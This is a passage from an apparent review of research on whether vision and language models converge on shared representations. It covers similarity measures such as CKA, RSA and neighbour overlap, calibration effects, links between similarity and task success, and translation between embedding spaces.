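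At that point the models still differed in ways that missing information does not easily explain. The similarity between vision and language models was 83–92% of that between two vision models when measured by CKA, which depends mainly on the few directions along which the pictures vary most. It was only 51–58% when measured by representational similarity analysis (RSA), which here compared the rank order of all pairwise distances. The RSA score was 0.75 with just the three most important directions of each space and fell to 0.55 when the rest were added. Each kind of model organised these remaining directions consistently, so they were not just noise.

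Vision and language models share some fine distinctions as well as broad categories. Within a single class, where only details distinguish one picture from another, the similarity between vision and language models was 77–85% of the similarity between vision models, a higher percentage than for all pictures together. The contrast between broad categories and details is therefore less sharp than the neighbour scores suggest.

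Koepke and colleagues also relaxed the one-to-one pairing that Huh and colleagues' proof relies on, by adding several captions for each picture or several pictures for each caption. Neighbour overlap fell again. They treat this as a weakness of the score rather than evidence against convergence. If a picture has eleven near copies in one space and a single caption in the other, the two lists of neighbours will differ whatever the models have learned.

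### Links and lengths

Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and uses them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Gröger and colleagues' contrast could therefore come from the use of distances rather than from the difference between local and global structure. Separating these explanations requires a global score that ignores exact distances.

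They used the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the items. In model A of the first section, with dog at 0, wolf at 1, cat at 3 and jellyfish at 7, the tree links dog to wolf, wolf to cat and cat to jellyfish. In model B, the jellyfish is at 20 and the tree is the same. In model C, the wolf and the cat swap places, and the tree shares only the wolf-cat link with model A's tree, so the overlap is one third.

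On the same 204 pairs of models, calibrated tree overlap generally rose with model size, much as neighbour overlap did. The two scores ranked the pairs almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.968. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to the global structure.

They then asked whether the models also agree on the lengths of the links they share. They divided all distances by a typical large distance in the same model, so that the overall scale would not matter, and gave each shared link a weight of

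exp(−|log(length in one model / length in the other)| / τ).

Here τ is a tolerance, unrelated to the calibration threshold. A 10% difference in length reduces the weight to 0.91 if τ is 1, to 0.39 if τ is 0.1, and almost to zero if τ is 0.01.

| Tolerance τ | Local score remaining | Global score remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The local and global scores fell at nearly the same rate, so requiring exact distances mattered much more than whether the comparison was local or global. Lower scores were inevitable, since a stricter test can only reduce the weights. More importantly, the increase in scores with model size also became weaker as the test became stricter.

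These percentages are about what one would expect if the two lengths of a shared link differed by only a fifth on average. That difference would be small on a map of cities, but distances in spaces with many dimensions tend to be similar anyway, so it is not strong evidence of a shared geometry.

### Tests of different strength

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies reach different conclusions because their tests differ in strength. If the distances between items are identical in two models, then the neighbours, the order of distances and the spanning tree are also identical, but none of these three guarantees identical distances. In larger sets of items, even identical neighbours do not guarantee identical trees. The Platonic hypothesis claims the strongest kind of match on this scale, while Huh and colleagues' main evidence is for one of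 the weakest.

#### The shrinking neighbourhood

Adding items to a collection while still counting ten neighbours makes each neighbourhood smaller. Suppose one model's layout is a copy of another's, except that every point has moved a short distance at random. The layouts share nearly all neighbours when the neighbourhoods are much wider than these movements and almost none when they are narrower, although the layouts are equally similar in both cases.

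Shi and colleagues measured overlap on sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. Between vision and language models, it fell from 0.091 on the smallest set to 0.0085 on the largest, or by about a third each time the set doubled. It fell by about 14% per doubling between pairs of vision models, and by about 1% between language models that differed only in their random starting weights. Overlap due to chance would halve with each doubling. When overlap was measured over a fixed percentage of the set, the scores were close to stable, as Koepke and colleagues had found.

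Shi and colleagues conclude that the collapse Koepke and colleagues report is at least partly an effect of scale. This contradicts Koepke and colleagues less than it seems to, because they also interpret the larger collections as a finer test. The different rates of decline support Koepke and colleagues, since models of the same kind still agree at scales where vision and language models do not. However, the collapse cannot show that the models' overall layouts are unrelated.

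#### What the trees add

A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. In the four-animal example, those links make up the whole tree. In the models Shi and colleagues tested, they made up about 85% of each tree and about 88% of the links that a vision model and a language model shared.

Tree overlap is therefore mostly another measure of nearest neighbours, which explains why You and colleagues found such a high correlation between the two. The remaining links connect separate groups, and in at least 93% of model pairs, the two models shared more of these links than chance would predict. But Shi and colleagues could not establish that this part of the overlap increases with model size, so You and colleagues have a much weaker case for global convergence than for global similarity.

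#### How calibration can remove a real trend

Shi and colleagues' most important objection concerns calibration. CKA's chance level differs from layer to layer because it depends on how many directions the items spread along in each layer. When researchers choose the best pair of layers before calibrating, the layers with the highest chance level tend to set the threshold, even if the best real score comes from other layers.

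Suppose one pair of layers scores 0.60 with a chance level of 0.20, and another scores 0.55 with a chance level of 0.50. The best score is 0.60, but the second pair's high chance level puts the threshold near 0.50, so the calibrated score is about 0.20. The first pair would score 0.50 if calibrated alone. If larger models have more layer pairs with high chance levels, calibration can make their similarity appear to fall even as their best-matching layers become more alike.

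Shi and colleagues tested this with four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size, averaged over the vision models.

| Language models | Parameters | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56–7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7–30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3–13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
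| Pythia | 0.07–6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend disappeared or reversed in the families where the chance level rose at least as fast as the raw score, but it survived in Pythia, where the raw score rose faster. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, at either the middle or the end of the models, calibrated CKA still rose with size in all four families. Gröger and colleagues' results therefore do not rule out global convergence, which is an open question again.

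They do not establish it either. Calibrating each pair of layers before choosing the best also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, which Shi and colleagues had not expected. The test included only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. Preprocessing matters as well. Huh and colleagues had capped unusually large activations before comparing models. Without that step, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layers reversed for CKA and even for neighbour overlap, from 0.84 to −0.92. It is hard to treat a result as a basic fact about the models when a routine preprocessing step changes its sign.

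The two papers also report different results for the version of CKA with a built-in correction for chance. Gröger and colleagues found that its trend vanished under calibration, while Shi and colleagues found that the trend changed by at most 0.06. Differences between the families may explain some of this gap, because Gröger and colleagues calculated one correlation across all families, whereas Shi and colleagues looked within each family.

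#### Stretched or rearranged

Two models might order all distances the same way and differ only because one stretches the long ones. This would explain high neighbour overlap with low agreement on distances. Shi and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simplified setting, where two contrastive learners with different training objectives end up with the same order of distances but different geometry.

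The vision and language models tested do not fit this explanation. Allowing any order-preserving curve, rather than only a straight line, to convert one model's squared distances to the other's explained only about 0.1% more of the disagreement. So the models order many distances differently.

More data may not remove such differences. Shi and colleagues trained linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress an input and reconstruct it. In these networks too, the next layer can undo any invertible change to the compressed representation, so the data alone do not determine its layout. Without a penalty on large weights, none of the 48 pairs of networks at any finite sample size agreed closely on neighbours or distances. With the penalty, pairs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples onwards. Image classifiers only partly followed this pattern, since with 250,000 training images all 96 pairs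 agreed on neighbours even without the penalty.

The measurements are evidence that vision and language models agree on broad categories and some finer distinctions. Models of the same kind agree much more on which inputs are neighbours. Whether the overall layouts of vision and language models appear to be converging depends on the choice of layers and preprocessing, and nobody has yet justified those choices independently of the results.

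### What a perfect match would mean

Even if better measurements one day showed a perfect match between models, that would not show what the models had converged on. *Reality and Practice* accepts that models are converging, but argues that they are converging on how often things occur together in the data, as in Huh and colleagues' proof, rather than on an ideal reality. For instance, dogs and leads appear together in photographs and captions because people walk dogs on leads. If people stopped doing so, the vectors for dogs and leads would move apart in later models, even though dogs themselves had not changed.

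The paper draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, which holds that members of a category need not share any one feature and that a word's meaning depends on how people use it. On this reading, pictures and text match because the same human practices shape both, within limits set by the physical world. The shared layout then reflects those practices at one point in time, and they continue to change. This reading fits the evidence at least as well as the Platonic one, because all the models learn from pictures that people chose to take and texts that people chose to write. Distinguishing between the two readings would require data much less influenced by human choices.

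A perfect match would also leave open what the models represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* applies a problem that Jerry Fodor raised in 1987. If an internal state occurs in response to dogs and to horses in poor light, it could represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it could represent anything that is a dog or a badly lit horse. Two models that both respond this way would match perfectly whichever description is right. The paper suggests deciding between the descriptions by looking at what the rest of the system does with the state.

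It also treats Gröger and colleagues' chance similarities as a practical example of Fodor's problem. The two are different because calibration can remove chance similarities, but even perfect calibration would not resolve the ambiguity between dogs and badly lit horses.

Koepke and colleagues compare their findings to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea of the *Umwelt*, the perceptual world particular to each species. A tick's world consists largely of warmth, and a bat's largely of echoes. These worlds can overlap without being incomplete versions of a single world. Similarly, a vision model and a language model may both separate cars from dogs, but one may arrange cars by angle and the other by make. Neither arrangement is a mistake that more training should correct. The comparison fits models whose inputs carry different information better than it fits two language models trained on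 much the same text.

Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*, make the bolder proposal that other kinds of model converge towards the structure of language. They appeal to the early Wittgenstein, who wrote that the limits of his language were the limits of his world. Most similarity scores are the same in both directions and cannot reveal such a tendency, so they used a score that can differ with direction. They started with a picture and found the ten captions nearest to its own. They then took the pictures those captions describe and found the ten pictures nearest to each. The test succeeds if the original picture is among these nearest pictures.

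This worked 57.7% of the time on average, compared with 56.6% when they started from a caption and looked for neighbours among pictures first. The difference was small but appeared in 530 of 638 model pairs. Models of three-dimensional shapes showed a larger difference in the same direction, 62.8% against 59.8%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this gap to how tightly each model packs its points, and language models' spaces are among the most tightly packed. In their simulations, a difference in packing alone produced the gap, so it could appear without any convergence. They also note that language models are more similar to one another than vision models are, which they take as a sign that language is near the end point. That comparison used uncalibrated CKA, and language models may resemble one another for other reasons, such as similar training text.

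The gap also did not vary with size in models from about six million to 72 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues regard this as evidence that the effect is robust, but it counts against the claim that models move towards language as they become more powerful. A better test would follow vision models through training and measure whether their neighbourhoods become more like those of a fixed language model.

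## Whether models that succeed at tasks organise concepts alike

If general concepts make a language model good at many tasks, then models that do well should have more similar concepts than models that do badly. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), Bansal and colleagues described the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after the opening of Tolstoy's novel, where happy families are all alike and each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. They predicted from it that models with more data, size or computing power should learn better versions of the same representations. Two studies of language models support the prediction, and a third found nearly the reverse.

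### Naming a concept from its description

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 67 openly available language models a reverse dictionary task, in which the model reads a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and supplies the word "moon". The descriptions covered 1,854 everyday objects. Before each description, the model saw worked examples, each consisting of a description, an arrow and the right word. Xu and colleagues used the vector at the final arrow in the next-to-last layer, just before the model names the object, as its representation of the concept.

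The best model, Meta's LLaMA3-70B, named 80% of the objects correctly after one example and 89% after 24. To check that it was not just copying labels from the examples, Xu and colleagues gave the test description a wrong label, such as a random letter, and included the pair among the examples. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong label. As they added correct examples of other concepts, it gave the right word more often.

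They then used RSA to compare the layouts of the concepts in different models. Models clustered together if they named more than 70% of the objects correctly, and were scattered if they named less than 50%. Models with layouts closer to LLaMA3-70B's tended to do better on multiple-choice tests of understanding and reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.83. For individual tests, the correlation ranged from 0.69 for common-sense questions to 0.86 for hard science questions.

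The measurement itself is fairly sound because it avoids the two sources of chance similarity that calibration corrects for. This form of RSA gives unrelated layouts a score of about zero however wide the models are, and Xu and colleagues used the same relative layer in every model instead of searching for the best match.

It is harder to tell why the successful models were alike. The number of parameters correlated at 0.915 with accuracy on the naming task, and larger models usually train on more text. About half of the models listed are snapshots of three models at earlier stages of training. One snapshot had trained on only half a billion tokens, while LLaMA3-70B had trained on more than 15 trillion. Some of the scattered models may therefore have incomplete training rather than a different system of concepts.

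The task could also produce some of the similarity by itself. If two models each answer correctly for 70% of the objects, both must be correct for at least 40% of them. Since the vectors come from just before the output, they may be similar partly because both models are about to produce the same word. The colour networks in the first section had the same problem. The problem matters less for the correlation with the other tests, but general differences in training could explain that correlation.

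### Comparisons with people

Xu and colleagues also compared LLaMA3-70B's representations with human judgements. In one test, people chose the odd one out of three objects. The model's choice was the object left out of the most similar pair. The table compares LLaMA3-70B with FastText, an older word-embedding model.

| Test | LLaMA3-70B | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's similarity ratings for word pairs | 0.78 | 0.46 |
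| Agreement with people's odd-one-out choices | 52% | 43% |
| Objects placed in the right category | 91% | 78% |

Guessing would match a third of people's odd-one-out choices, and the highest achievable score is about 68% because people's choices are not fully consistent. The model did worst when people had chosen by colour, as might be expected of a system trained only on text. It did better at ranking objects within a category, such as animals by size or danger. Its rankings correlated with people's ratings at more than 0.5 on 48 of 52 such scales.

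The brain data came from scans of three people as they looked at pictures of 720 of the objects. A linear map from the model's vectors predicted activity across much of the visual system, especially in areas that respond to categories such as faces and places. In the areas that process simpler visual features, vectors derived from people's similarity judgements explained more of the activity than the model's did.

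These results suggest that the way LLaMA3-70B organises concepts reflects more than its own way of choosing words. But they concern a single model, so they do not show that other successful models resemble people in the same respects. According to *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), larger models' ratings were closer to people's on most dimensions of meaning, but not on emotion or animacy.

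Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that models "do not necessarily draw on these representations during typical text generation". A model might organise its concepts much as people do when asked to name an object, but rely on something else when it answers a question.

### How context moves a concept

A language model's vector for a word changes with the text around it. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, asked whether it changes in the same way in different models. They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept", and in five others that drew attention to specific aspects, such as the feelings the word evokes or its physical properties. They subtracted each word's vector in the neutral sentence from its vector in each of the others to measure how the context changed it.

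The arrows varied widely from word to word, and no single direction accounted for more than about 15% of their variation. Their directions varied less for concrete words than for abstract ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less.

Hu and colleagues then used CKA, corrected for chance, to compare the arrows in 16 models with those in Qwen2.5-32B, which had the highest score on the MMLU exam. Similarity to Qwen2.5-32B correlated at 0.78 with MMLU scores and 0.31 with model size. On a second measure, which compares the main directions of variation across words, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.67, so how much more strongly similarity correlates with exam scores than with size depends partly on the measure.

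Size is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but training data might. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters scored 54.8 on MMLU, while a Qwen2.5 model with only three billion scored 65.6. The Llama model was trained on about 1.8 trillion tokens and the Qwen model on up to 18 trillion. In this group, a high MMLU score partly reflects more and newer data, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate data quality from capability.

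The choice of reference is another problem, because five of the 16 models belong to the same Qwen2.5 family. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) found that concepts had a similar structure in Qwen models of different sizes but matched only weakly across families. Successful models from another family might therefore closely resemble one another but not the reference. Comparing every model with every other would show whether that happens.

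Hu and colleagues' best evidence is a test of prediction. They set aside a fifth of the words and tried to predict how each would move in one model from the way it moved in another. Suppose that in Qwen2.5-7B, the sentence about feelings moves "wolf" in nearly the same direction as "shark" and in a very different direction from "carpet". To predict the arrow for "wolf" in Llama 3.1, they averaged the Llama arrows for the other words and gave "shark" a large weight and "carpet" a small one:

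predicted arrow = Σ sⱼφⱼ / Σ|sⱼ|.

Here φⱼ is word j's arrow in Llama, and sⱼ is the cosine similarity between the arrows for word j and "wolf" in Qwen. The predictions matched the real arrows' lengths and directions better than chance, even after subtracting the average movement of all words. When Hu and colleagues shuffled the weights, the match was close to zero. The test also worked with a Mistral model and a Gemma model as targets.

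This is stronger evidence of shared structure than a correlation with exam scores, because the relations between concepts in one model contain usable information about another. It also covers how concepts shift with context, not just their fixed layout. It does not test whether the models use these shifts when they answer questions, or compare successful models with unsuccessful ones.

### More alike on the problems they fail

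Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared problems by difficulty rather than models by success. They gave 14 models 800 test problems, 200 each on school maths, science, common misconceptions and everyday scenes, and later added two larger models. They recorded each model's representations at the last token of the problem, before it wrote anything.

The average CKA between models was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. Neighbour overlap was also higher on the hard problems, at 0.645 against 0.584. The pattern held when the two larger models were included. It also appeared in four base models, so instruction tuning had not caused it.

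| Type of problem | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy ones |
|---|---|
| Science | +0.110 |
| Common misconceptions | +0.084 |
| Everyday scenes | +0.007 |
| Maths | −0.122 |

The overall effect varies by test. It is clear for two tests, almost absent for a third and reversed for maths. Usama and Chang suggest that models that succeed at arithmetic have to work alike because there are few correct ways to do it, whereas a science question can be answered in more ways. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result and say that it needs independent testing.

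The CKA scores are uncalibrated, which is a serious flaw when each group has so few problems. For random vectors with 3,000 dimensions, the expected CKA is about 0.94 with 201 items and 0.93 with 224. The chance level for real representations is lower, but chance could still account for much of both scores. The gap between the scores may still be real, because the groups are almost the same size and neighbour overlap, which has a chance level below 0.03 here, shows a gap in the same direction. Calibrated scores for each group would show how much of the CKA gap is real.

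The measure of difficulty is also doubtful. Qwen-2.5-14B solved 51% of the problems, while a model from the same family about a ninth of its size solved 55%. OLMo-2-7B solved only 28%. The scoring program probably failed to recognise some models' answers. If so, the "hard" group includes problems on which models had trouble with the answer format, and models may be alike on them for reasons unrelated to reasoning.

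Usama and Chang base their explanation on attention weights. In six models, attention was more spread out on problems that fewer models solved. They suggest that spreading attention widely makes each model mix the input in much the same way. But a longer problem gives attention more tokens to spread over, so length could produce the same correlation.

#### Untrained models

The models' representations were more similar with random weights (average CKA 0.864) than after training (0.612). Usama and Chang conclude that training makes models diverge from a common starting point set by their architecture.

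Another reading is that the untrained models may share a sensitivity to wording rather than concepts. A network with random weights still mixes the vectors of its input tokens, so problems with many words in common tend to end up close together. This can happen in every such network, whatever the words mean. Training could replace this similarity of wording with similarity of meaning and still lower the total score.

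*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) also found higher CKA between two models before training than after. The paper attributes this to a few very large activations that distort the score in trained models. Neighbour overlap, which is much less sensitive to them, was three to six times higher after training. But in Usama and Chang's study, neighbour overlap fell from 0.592 to 0.435 with training, so large activations may not explain their result.

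Trained models can also show similarity on meaningless input. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) compared 16 models and found an average representational similarity analysis (RSA) score of 0.31 even for lists of made-up words. Ordinary sentences scored higher, so meaning contributes to the similarity, but a raw score alone does not show how much conceptual structure models share.

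### Early layers, late layers and correct answers

Usama and Chang next divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They interpret this to mean that models encode a problem similarly and then reason about it differently.

Even models that reason alike can be expected to show some decline in similarity towards the output, as Doshi and colleagues found with artificial grammars. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

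Another limitation is that every measurement is taken at the last token of the problem. A model that writes out a calculation does much of its reasoning after that point, as it writes the steps. The late layers at that token may reflect how the model is about to begin its answer, which could differ between two models that go on to use the same method.

The paper's last experiment tested whether models share information about correctness and use it. A probe trained on one model to predict its successes was right 66% of the time when applied to another model. Always guessing the more common outcome would be right 62.9% of the time, so the gain was about three percentage points. It is also unclear what the probe could detect in the second model, because the paper describes no map between the two models' coordinates.

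Usama and Chang then removed the directions that the probe relied on. This changed 1.5% of the answers in a first test, limited to the five problems that all 14 models had solved, and 5.5% in a broader test. They conclude that shared information about correctness plays little part in producing answers.

That may be true, but it reveals little about shared concepts. If the probe was weak, it may have missed most of the relevant information, and removing its directions would leave that information in place. More importantly, a sign that an answer is likely to be right is different from the knowledge needed to find it. For example, a student's confidence may predict their chemistry exam result well, but they would still know the same chemistry if they lost that confidence.

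Other studies disagree about how general such signs are even within one model. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) found that probes trained on trivia questions also predicted success on other knowledge tests, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026) found that probes on a smaller Gemma model were less accurate on new datasets and no better than chance on a different type of task. A weak result across models is therefore unsurprising, whether or not the models' concepts match.

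### Successful models and easy problems

The studies look contradictory partly because Xu and colleagues compared stronger models with weaker ones, while Usama and Chang compared hard problems with easy ones. Suppose two weak models have a similarity of 0.70 on hard problems and 0.60 on easy ones, while two strong models have 0.90 and 0.80. The strong pair is more alike on both kinds of problem, which fits Xu and colleagues' findings. Both pairs are more alike on the hard problems, which fits Usama and Chang's. Neither study rules out this combination, and a single experiment could test it by calculating calibrated similarity scores on the same groups of problems for pairs of models at several levels of success.

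The vectors also represent different things in each study. Xu and colleagues compared representations of single objects, and Hu and colleagues compared the movements of single words. Usama and Chang compared representations of whole problems, which combine many concepts with a question and the start of an answer. Two models could represent "magnet" and "iron" similarly and still represent a question about a compass differently.

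Wu and Khosla gave one model a set of sentences and another model altered versions, then measured how well the models' layouts still matched. Changing "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president" made almost no difference, although it changes the answer to who gave the advice. Changing "Nobody is riding the bicycle" to "A person is riding the bicycle" weakened the match considerably, and across such pairs RSA fell from 0.43 to 0.18. A high score between two models is therefore little evidence that they agree on who did what to whom.

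The type of task also matters. MMLU and most of Xu and colleagues' tests depend heavily on knowledge about the world. Koepke and colleagues found that, past a certain point, language models with better reasoning scores were no longer more similar to a vision model, with or without training after pretraining. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that this result depends on which pictures and captions are used for the comparison. On one collection, models with better MMLU and science scores matched a vision model more closely. The paper suggests that this similarity increases with abilities that rely on knowledge of meaning, but not with every ability.

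Models with identical concepts could still differ in how well they perform tasks. Chen, Chen and colleagues point out in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) that a model may represent Newton, apples and the year 1666 as closely related and still be unable to retrieve an exact detail from much earlier in a long text. In one of their small experiments, a model that compressed everything it had read into a fixed-size memory failed at exact retrieval 99.4% of the time. Adding one layer that could access the whole text reduced the errors to zero. They also found that similarity between representations did not predict capability.

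Both studies that link similarity to success used only base models, so later training on question answering or summarisation cannot have produced the similarity they found. Pretraining may still have included similar material; about a quarter of Llama 3's pretraining data, for example, was maths and reasoning. The correlations are consistent with such tasks leading models to form the same concepts, but equally consistent with large models becoming alike because they were trained on much of the same text.

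## Translating one model's semantic space into another's

A similarity score compares how two models arrange a set of already-paired items. Translation tests whether the match is good enough to predict one model's vectors from the other's. Researchers find a map from one space to the other, apply it to the first model's vector for a new item, and check whether the result is close to the second model's vector for that item.

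Models A and B from the first section have the same nearest neighbours but would still fail this test. Both place the dog at 0, the wolf at 1 and the cat at 3, but the jellyfish is at 7 in model A and at 20 in model B. A map from A to B that can only stretch and shift the line must leave every position unchanged to place the dog and the wolf correctly. It then places the cat correctly too, but it puts the jellyfish at 7, where the nearest animal in model B is the cat.

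The map has to be tested on new items, because a linear map with enough free parameters can fit any small set of pairs perfectly. The type of map also matters. A rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so it can succeed only if the layouts already roughly match, whereas a general linear map can stretch a space and a neural network can bend it. In *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026), researchers fitted a rotation (reflections allowed) between independently trained models that each place images and texts in one space. They fitted it on images alone, but it also brought the models' text vectors much closer together.

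### Learning to translate without paired texts

Researchers usually fit such a map on texts run through both models. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, fitted one without shared texts. They used one embedding model's vectors for a million short passages of questions and Wikipedia text, and another model's vectors for a million different passages.

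Their translator, vec2vec, has an input network and an output network for each model. The input networks convert vectors into a common latent space, an intermediate space that the translator builds during training, and the output networks convert them back. To translate a vector, vec2vec takes it in through the first model's input network and out through the second model's output network. Training combines four goals:

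- Realistic output: another network tries to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator trains to make them indistinguishable. The same applies to vectors in the common space.
- Reconstruction: a vector that enters the common space and returns to its own model should come back unchanged.
- Cycle consistency: a vector that goes to the other model's space and back should end up where it started.
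- Preserved similarities: two texts should be about as similar after translation as before.

Training only for realistic output would give the translated vectors the right overall distribution, but it might put passages about tax where passages about tides belong. Cycle consistency does not rule this out, because translating back can undo the swap. Preserving similarities helps, since tax and tides relate differently to other subjects. When Jha and colleagues removed either the cycle consistency goal or the similarity goal, accuracy for one pair of models fell from 91% to zero.

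Accuracy was the share of new passages whose translated vector was closer to the right passage's vector than to any of 8,191 others. Across the 20 directions of translation between five embedding models, it ranged from 82% to 100%. In the six directions between GTE, E5 and Stella, which were all built on the same pretrained model, BERT, the vectors matched at least 99% of the time even without translation. In the other 14 directions, accuracy was 0% without translation and at least 82% with it.

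| Direction | Passages, untranslated | Passages, translated | Tweets, translated | Medical records, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to E5 (both from BERT) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Granite to GTR | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Granite to GTE | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| E5 to GTR | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

Jha and colleagues suggest that vec2vec's translations do not depend on subject matter, but the results on medical records count against this. GTE's vectors matched E5's for 98% of the records without translation, so the two models already represented them similarly, and the translator made the match worse. Even the worst results were still better than chance. In translation from E5 to GTR, the right record ranked about 1,030th on average, while a random order would put it around 4,096th.

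Translation also failed between CLIP, a model trained partly on images, and GTE or E5, with accuracy of 1% or less in both directions. Granite did better, with 35% accuracy from Granite to CLIP and 72% from CLIP to Granite. Training was also unstable, and only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy for models with different origins. The main results come from the best of several runs.

Jha and colleagues tested whether translated vectors carry usable content by comparing translated vectors of medical records with the target model's vectors for 2,673 disease descriptions. When the two models had different origins, a correct description was among the ten closest for 9–36% of records. The figure was 3–20% with untranslated vectors and 76–100% with the target model's own vectors of the records. Translation therefore preserved some of the meaning but lost most of what the target model could have used.

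Jha and colleagues interpret their results as support for a "Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, networks trained with the same objective and kind of data come to share enough structure for a translator to learn to connect them without paired examples. The results support this for several pairs of text models, but they do not establish a single universal space, because Jha and colleagues trained a separate translator for each pair, and each translator built its own common space.

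### Simpler maps and harder pairs

In *mini-vec2vec*, Dar (2025) repeated the main experiment with a single linear map kept close to a rotation. This method does not need paired texts either. It sorts each model's vectors into 20 clusters and matches clusters across models by how similar each one is to the other clusters in its own model. Using the centres of the matched clusters as landmarks, it provisionally pairs texts with similar positions relative to them. It then improves the map through repeated rounds of fitting and matching.

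With only 60,000 passages, accuracy was 96–100% in all 20 directions and barely varied across three runs. Accuracy from E5 to GTR was 96%, compared with 82% for vec2vec. Each run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec took days on a graphics processor. Vec2vec's errors on these passages therefore came mostly from its training method rather than from differences between the models. Dar's test did not cover the medical records or CLIP, so vec2vec's failures there could have either cause.

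After translation, the spaces are similar enough to identify a text with high accuracy, but they do not coincide. The average cosine similarity between Dar's translated vectors and their targets was between 0.49 and 0.71, or angles of about 61° to 45°. The similarities are this low partly because the method first subtracts each space's average vector, which all texts have in common. In a space with 768 dimensions, unrelated vectors are almost at right angles, so a vector can be 60° from its target and still be closer to it than to 8,191 others.

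Rotations also work for some other models. According to *DuoJEPA* (2026), an unrestricted linear map between two separately trained spaces was at most slightly better than a rotation.

Translation between vision and language models is harder. In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) tried to match photographs with captions without using any examples of correct matches. They tested 21 pairs of vision and text models five times each, and counted a map between two models as a failure if, on average, more than 5% of captions ranked above the right one. Maps fitted to one pair of models at a time failed in 68 of 105 cases. The score that the fitting procedure maximises could be high even when the matches were wrong.

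Yin and colleagues then combined all the vision models into one space and all the text models into another. They could do this without captions because every vision model had processed the same images and every text model the same texts. A single rotation between the two combined spaces gave a working map for every pair of models. The pairs that had failed before must therefore have had enough structure in common to be translated, so a failed search is weak evidence that no translation exists.

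The match was still coarse. On average, 0.99% of captions ranked above the right one, which would be about 400 in a collection of 40,000. This fits Koepke and colleagues' finding that vision and language models share few close neighbours in large collections.

### Five language models in one space

In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) looked for a single space that would fit five language models, each with one to two billion parameters. Qwen2.5, Pythia, SmolLM2 and OLMo are transformers, each from a different organisation. The fifth, Mamba, is a state-space model, which compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size memory.

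Gabriel and colleagues gave all five models the same short texts, averaged each model's vectors over each text, and kept the 100 directions of greatest variation. They rotated each model's vectors towards the average of all five, so that no model served as the standard, then recalculated the average and repeated the process until it stopped changing. Using texts left out of the fitting, they checked whether one model's vector for a text was closer to another model's vector for the same text than to that model's vectors for 31 other texts.

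At the final layer, this worked 91% of the time on one set of texts and 93% on another, compared with 3% by chance. Separate linear maps for each pair of models reached 82% and 85%. Each of those maps had up to four million free parameters but was fitted on only 128 texts, which probably explains why the more restricted rotations did better. The task was much easier than Jha and colleagues' because there were 32 candidates instead of 8,192 and known pairs were available for fitting.

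In the middle layers, the rotations were right only 26–40% of the time, and the linear maps 56–67%. The middle layers therefore contain related information, but their layouts differ by more than a rotation. A better match at the final layer is plausible because, under the conditions of the identifiability theorem, models with identical output probabilities must have linearly related final layers. It contrasts with the late-layer divergence that Usama and Chang reported, although they examined only the last token of each problem.

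The shared space also worked for some types of text that it had not been fitted on. With ten candidates for each text, where guessing would be right 10% of the time, matching accuracy was 90% for commands and lists and 81% for prose full of numbers. It was only 30% for mathematical expressions and 24% for text dense with logical or mathematical symbols. Each type had only ten items. The low accuracy on notation may also be due to the fitting rather than the models, since accuracy on code and non-English text rose from 45% to 84% when Gabriel and colleagues included such texts in the fit. They did not try the same with notation.

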